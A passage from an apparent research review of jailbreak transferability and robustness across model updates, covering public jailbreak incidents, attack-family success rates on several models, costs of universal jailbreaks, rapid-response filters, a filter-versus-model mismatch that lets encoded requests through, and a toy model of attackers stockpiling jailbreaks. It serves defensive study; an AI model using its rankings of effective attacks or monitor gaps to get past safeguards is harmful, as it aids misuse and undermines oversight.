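Angell's results and Mitra's seem to conflict. In Angell's distillation experiments, stock prompts that worked well against the student scored roughly 0.5 or more out of 1 on the teacher, even before training made the two models more alike. Very few of Mitra's attacks still worked on a different model generation. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Angell and colleagues used the most harmful of ten replies, while Mitra used one reply at temperature zero. If each reply had an independent 6% chance of being harmful, at least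 one of ten would be harmful 46% of the time.

The attacks also differed. People shared stock jailbreaks because they worked in many places, whereas Mitra's search rewarded success on a single model. Five of the six encodings in the Gemma grid also disguise the text, so up to 240 of its 288 cells contain the kind of attack that Angell and colleagues found least likely to transfer.

This suggests that some attack families exploit representations that many models share, so their success changes gradually as a model's representations change, while others depend on quirks that an update can remove or create. This is one explanation that fits all the results, including the gap between personas and ciphers, the partial transfer of image jailbreaks between models with the same starting weights, and the jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned copies of Llama-2.

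It fits less well when it sorts attack families by appearance. AIM is a persona written in plain English, but it worked on a minority of models and stopped working on one after a round of mostly harmless training. GCG's suffixes are gibberish, but their success follows the refusal direction, and some worked on every request on a different vision-language model. A single family can contain both kinds of attack, as the persona family does, so a developer can't tell from an attack's name whether it will weaken gradually or stop working abruptly.

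The claim that success changes gradually also lacks a direct test. Such a test would need many versions of one target model, each slightly different from the last, and a new search for attacks on each version. The distillation runs come closest, but they varied the student instead of the target. In those runs, similarity rose sharply near the start and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think the curves differ because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

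Similarity may be least useful for safety patches, the updates that developers most want to assess. A listener at Angell's talk raised the case of a Llama model before and after it learns to refuse. The two versions would represent ordinary prompts almost identically but respond to harmful ones completely differently. Angell replied that ordinary prompts are a harder test, so a correlation there is stronger evidence, but he accepted that such counterexamples exist. A safety patch is meant to create such a case, since it should change what the model refuses and leave everything else alone.

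## Evidence from deployed models, public benchmarks and patching

Companies that run chatbots patch them after someone reports a jailbreak. Sometimes they retrain the model, but often they only change a filter that checks requests or replies. Reports of these patches show how attacks fare against real products, but the date given for a jailbreak is usually the day someone noticed it, and the weakness may be much older.

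### Three jailbreaks that became public

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government seemed to be reacting to a jailbreak that presented a search for security flaws as ordinary code repair. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, government, company and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

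Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were available again by 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they also block many harmless security requests.

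Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that Fable 5 changed between its launch and the order. The technique probably worked from the first day, so its discovery would not show a jump in success rate. How serious the attack was depends on how success is defined. It got Fable 5 to do something the filters were supposed to block, but Anthropic says the filters blocked that behaviour only as a precaution.

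Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide. In one example, a jailbreak lets a model discover Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. That jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today, when every scanner can. An attack's severity can therefore fall while the attack and the model stay the same. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would also score zero.

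In June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 that used several AI agents to do the prompting. SecurityWeek reported that the hacker posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Screenshots can't settle the question, since they don't show how often the method works.

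In the third case, the weakness was clearly older than the model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without any changes, so attackers who already had it didn't need a new best response. DeepSeek also can't fix the copies that other people run, because a developer can't patch an open-weight model that it no longer hosts, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

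### Attack rankings on three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to three Claude models. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and ran the study independently of Anthropic. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful. The success rates were:

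| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewording (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Persuasion in a single prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the topics. Overall, tree search was the most successful attack on every model. But persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and on some topics this changed the order of the attacks. For requests about criminal and economic harm, tree search's success rate rose from 2.9% to 11.3% between the two versions, while persuasion's rose from 0.5% to 15.7% and overtook it. For requests that endanger children, tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with the same update. Mitra's study of the Gemma models also found that a newer version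 wasn't always safer.

The success rate of persuasion attacks appears to have jumped, but the update may not have caused all of the increase. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer model to write the attacks. He argues that a better attacker should have helped both attack families about equally, and that it can't explain why child-safety attacks became less successful. The first argument is weak because a persuasion attack uses only one prompt, so it depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search can recover from a poor first prompt. As Franco says, running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done it.

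The models also differ in how often they reply. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of the gap disappears. The persuasion rates are still far apart, at 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That matters to users with legitimate questions, but an attack that gets an empty reply has still failed.

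Which model looks worst depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one vote is enough, attacks succeed slightly more often on Opus 4.8 (10.39%) than on Fable 5.1 (9.91%). If all five must agree, the rate is 1.37% on Opus 4.8 and 4.11% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its averages

Fixed templates, which failed against Claude, did comparatively well against open models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team includes researchers from universities and from companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. Averaged over the eight models, the most successful attack categories were role-play and templates, and attacks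 that wrap a request in a structured format. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the contrast with Claude is only suggestive.

Maple and colleagues sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by eleven attacks, with one prompt per attempt. A reply counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave practical help with it, with only the second test applying to privacy and sexual content. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

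resilience gap = unsafe replies under attack − unsafe replies to plain requests

Overall, the models gave unsafe replies to 18.65% of disguised requests and 11.08% of plain ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. The difference was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. These three may have recognised the disguises and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have misread their replies. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

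The overall gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the versions, so the fall isn't evidence that models improved.

A model with a negative gap can still be vulnerable to some attacks, because the gap averages over attacks and an attacker needs only the best one. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 11% of plain requests. Ten attacks succeed 2% of the time because the model recognises them, and the eleventh succeeds 90% of the time. The average under attack is 10%, so the gap is −1 point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be a real example. It had a negative gap in this benchmark, but FAR.AI's attackers, using different requests and a different test of success, almost always succeeded against it.

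Attacks made unsafe replies much more common on the topics that models refused most reliably when asked plainly. The share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass destruction. The violent crime baseline represents only 3 unsafe replies out of 192.

Errors by the automated judge make all these rates uncertain. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it flagged safe replies that often in the benchmark itself, every model, even a perfectly safe one, would have a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The measured rates are far lower, so the judge's error rates must be different on the benchmark's replies than on the labelled ones, and the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

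Partly because of these errors, Maple and colleagues don't publish a breakdown of each model's results by type of attack, so readers can't tell from the benchmark whether the most effective attack differs between models.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Another measure of robustness is how much work an attack takes. By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. To count, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it.

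UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and over 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute doesn't name the systems, and two aren't enough to establish a trend.

The two times also measure different things, because the first expert exploited a weakness that was already public, while the second had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the time needed to break the second system might fall from hours to minutes without any change to the model.

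How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the topic and on access to the weights. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates based on human labour may therefore overstate the effort an attack now takes.

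In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal attack cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

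This is compatible with Franco's results for Fable 5, because he counted attacks that worked on a single request. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

UK AISI also used attacks from a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. The competition compared different models, so it doesn't show whether any one of them became weaker after an update.

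The evidence points to both steadily improving defenses and sudden failures. The best-defended products have become much harder to break on the topics that worry their developers most, but these gains don't reliably carry over to other topics, other companies or even the next version of the same product.

### Rapid response and layers of filters

Anthropic's patch in June is an example of what researchers call rapid response, in which a developer collects a few examples of a new attack, often has a language model write many variations, and trains a filter to catch them. This is meant to block a whole family of attacks soon after its discovery, without predicting it. The process is closer to repeated retraining, which has regret guarantees, than to an equilibrium, because the defence improves only after an attack.

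The value of rapid response depends on how well the filter generalises. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for the specific technique in the report, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different attack on the same weakness. KataGo's patched networks and Kirch and colleagues' probes both did badly on attacks that their training hadn't included, which is a reason for caution. A fair test would try the filter on variations of the attack left out of its training, and would also measure how many harmless requests it blocks.

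The wider safety margin is one way to catch unseen variations of an attack. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly altered attack is less likely to pass. The idea resembles randomised smoothing, which guarantees that a classifier's output stays the same within a certain distance of an image. The safety margin has no such proof, and it also blocks some harmless requests near the boundary.

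Fast patching helps only once someone has noticed the attack. If attackers secretly use a jailbreak for 60 days and the developer then blocks it in three, the model is exposed for 63 days. Blocking it in one day instead would shorten the exposure by only 3%. Anthropic therefore also works on detection. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it invites security researchers to report new ones.

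*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks against complete systems, with filters on both requests and replies. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, so tests of models without filters may overstate how well attacks work in practice.

But "at least one" means the best filter may differ from attack to attack, and a developer doesn't know which attack is coming. Running all the filters at once would solve this but cause more false alarms. If each of five filters independently flagged 2% of harmless requests, together they would block 9.6%. Xin and colleagues also conclude that filters need a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless requests through.

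Filters can use less computation if they run in stages. In a newer design from Anthropic, a lightweight classifier checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second stage instead of refusing them. Anthropic has also developed probes that read the model's activations and add little computation.

Filters can also create a new kind of abrupt change. UK AISI warns that a more capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. If a developer upgrades the chatbot but keeps the old filter, encoded requests that used to fail because the chatbot couldn't read them may now succeed, because the new chatbot can read them and the filter still can't. The success rate of these attacks would jump even if the new chatbot refused harmful requests it could read as often as the old one did. A probe on the chatbot's activations might avoid this mismatch,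 since it draws on what the chatbot has understood.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody revealed or detected. A criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it or enter a public competition. Automated studies also miss some successful attacks. In Franco's study, the five judges saw only the replies that a first scorer had flagged, so any harmful reply the scorer did not flag counted as a failed attack.

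Attackers may also be waiting for better models. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, explores this with a toy model. An attacker has one jailbreak and chooses how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the developer may improve its filters or someone else may report the same weakness. Meanwhile, AI capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain. The expected value of waiting is then

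2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best delay is

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The essay sets τ at about 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation group METR of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. With this τ, the attacker should wait whenever the jailbreak's half-life h is longer than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best delay is 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of still working, but a success is worth four times as much, so the expected value is 1.9 times that of using it immediately.

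The model shows why an attacker could benefit from waiting, but it isn't evidence that anyone waits. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, by analogy with software exploits. Nobody has measured the half-life of an unused jailbreak. The model also assumes that the attacker picks a single moment to use a jailbreak, whereas a real attacker could use it sparingly now and keep it for later. It further assumes that developers fix the jailbreaks they discover, but DeepSeek apparently hadn't fixed the one for its earlier model.

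The author acknowledges that the value of misuse might grow faster than the model assumes. If it doubled every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months to use a jailbreak with a half-life of h months would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). This rises with Δ if h is greater than τ and falls if h is smaller. If τ were 4.3 months, for example, an attacker would hold the jailbreak for as long as possible at a half-life of 4.4 months, but use it at once at 4.2. If developers became slightly faster at finding and fixing weaknesses, attackers could therefore use many stored jailbreaks at the same time, and the models would seem to have suddenly become weaker.
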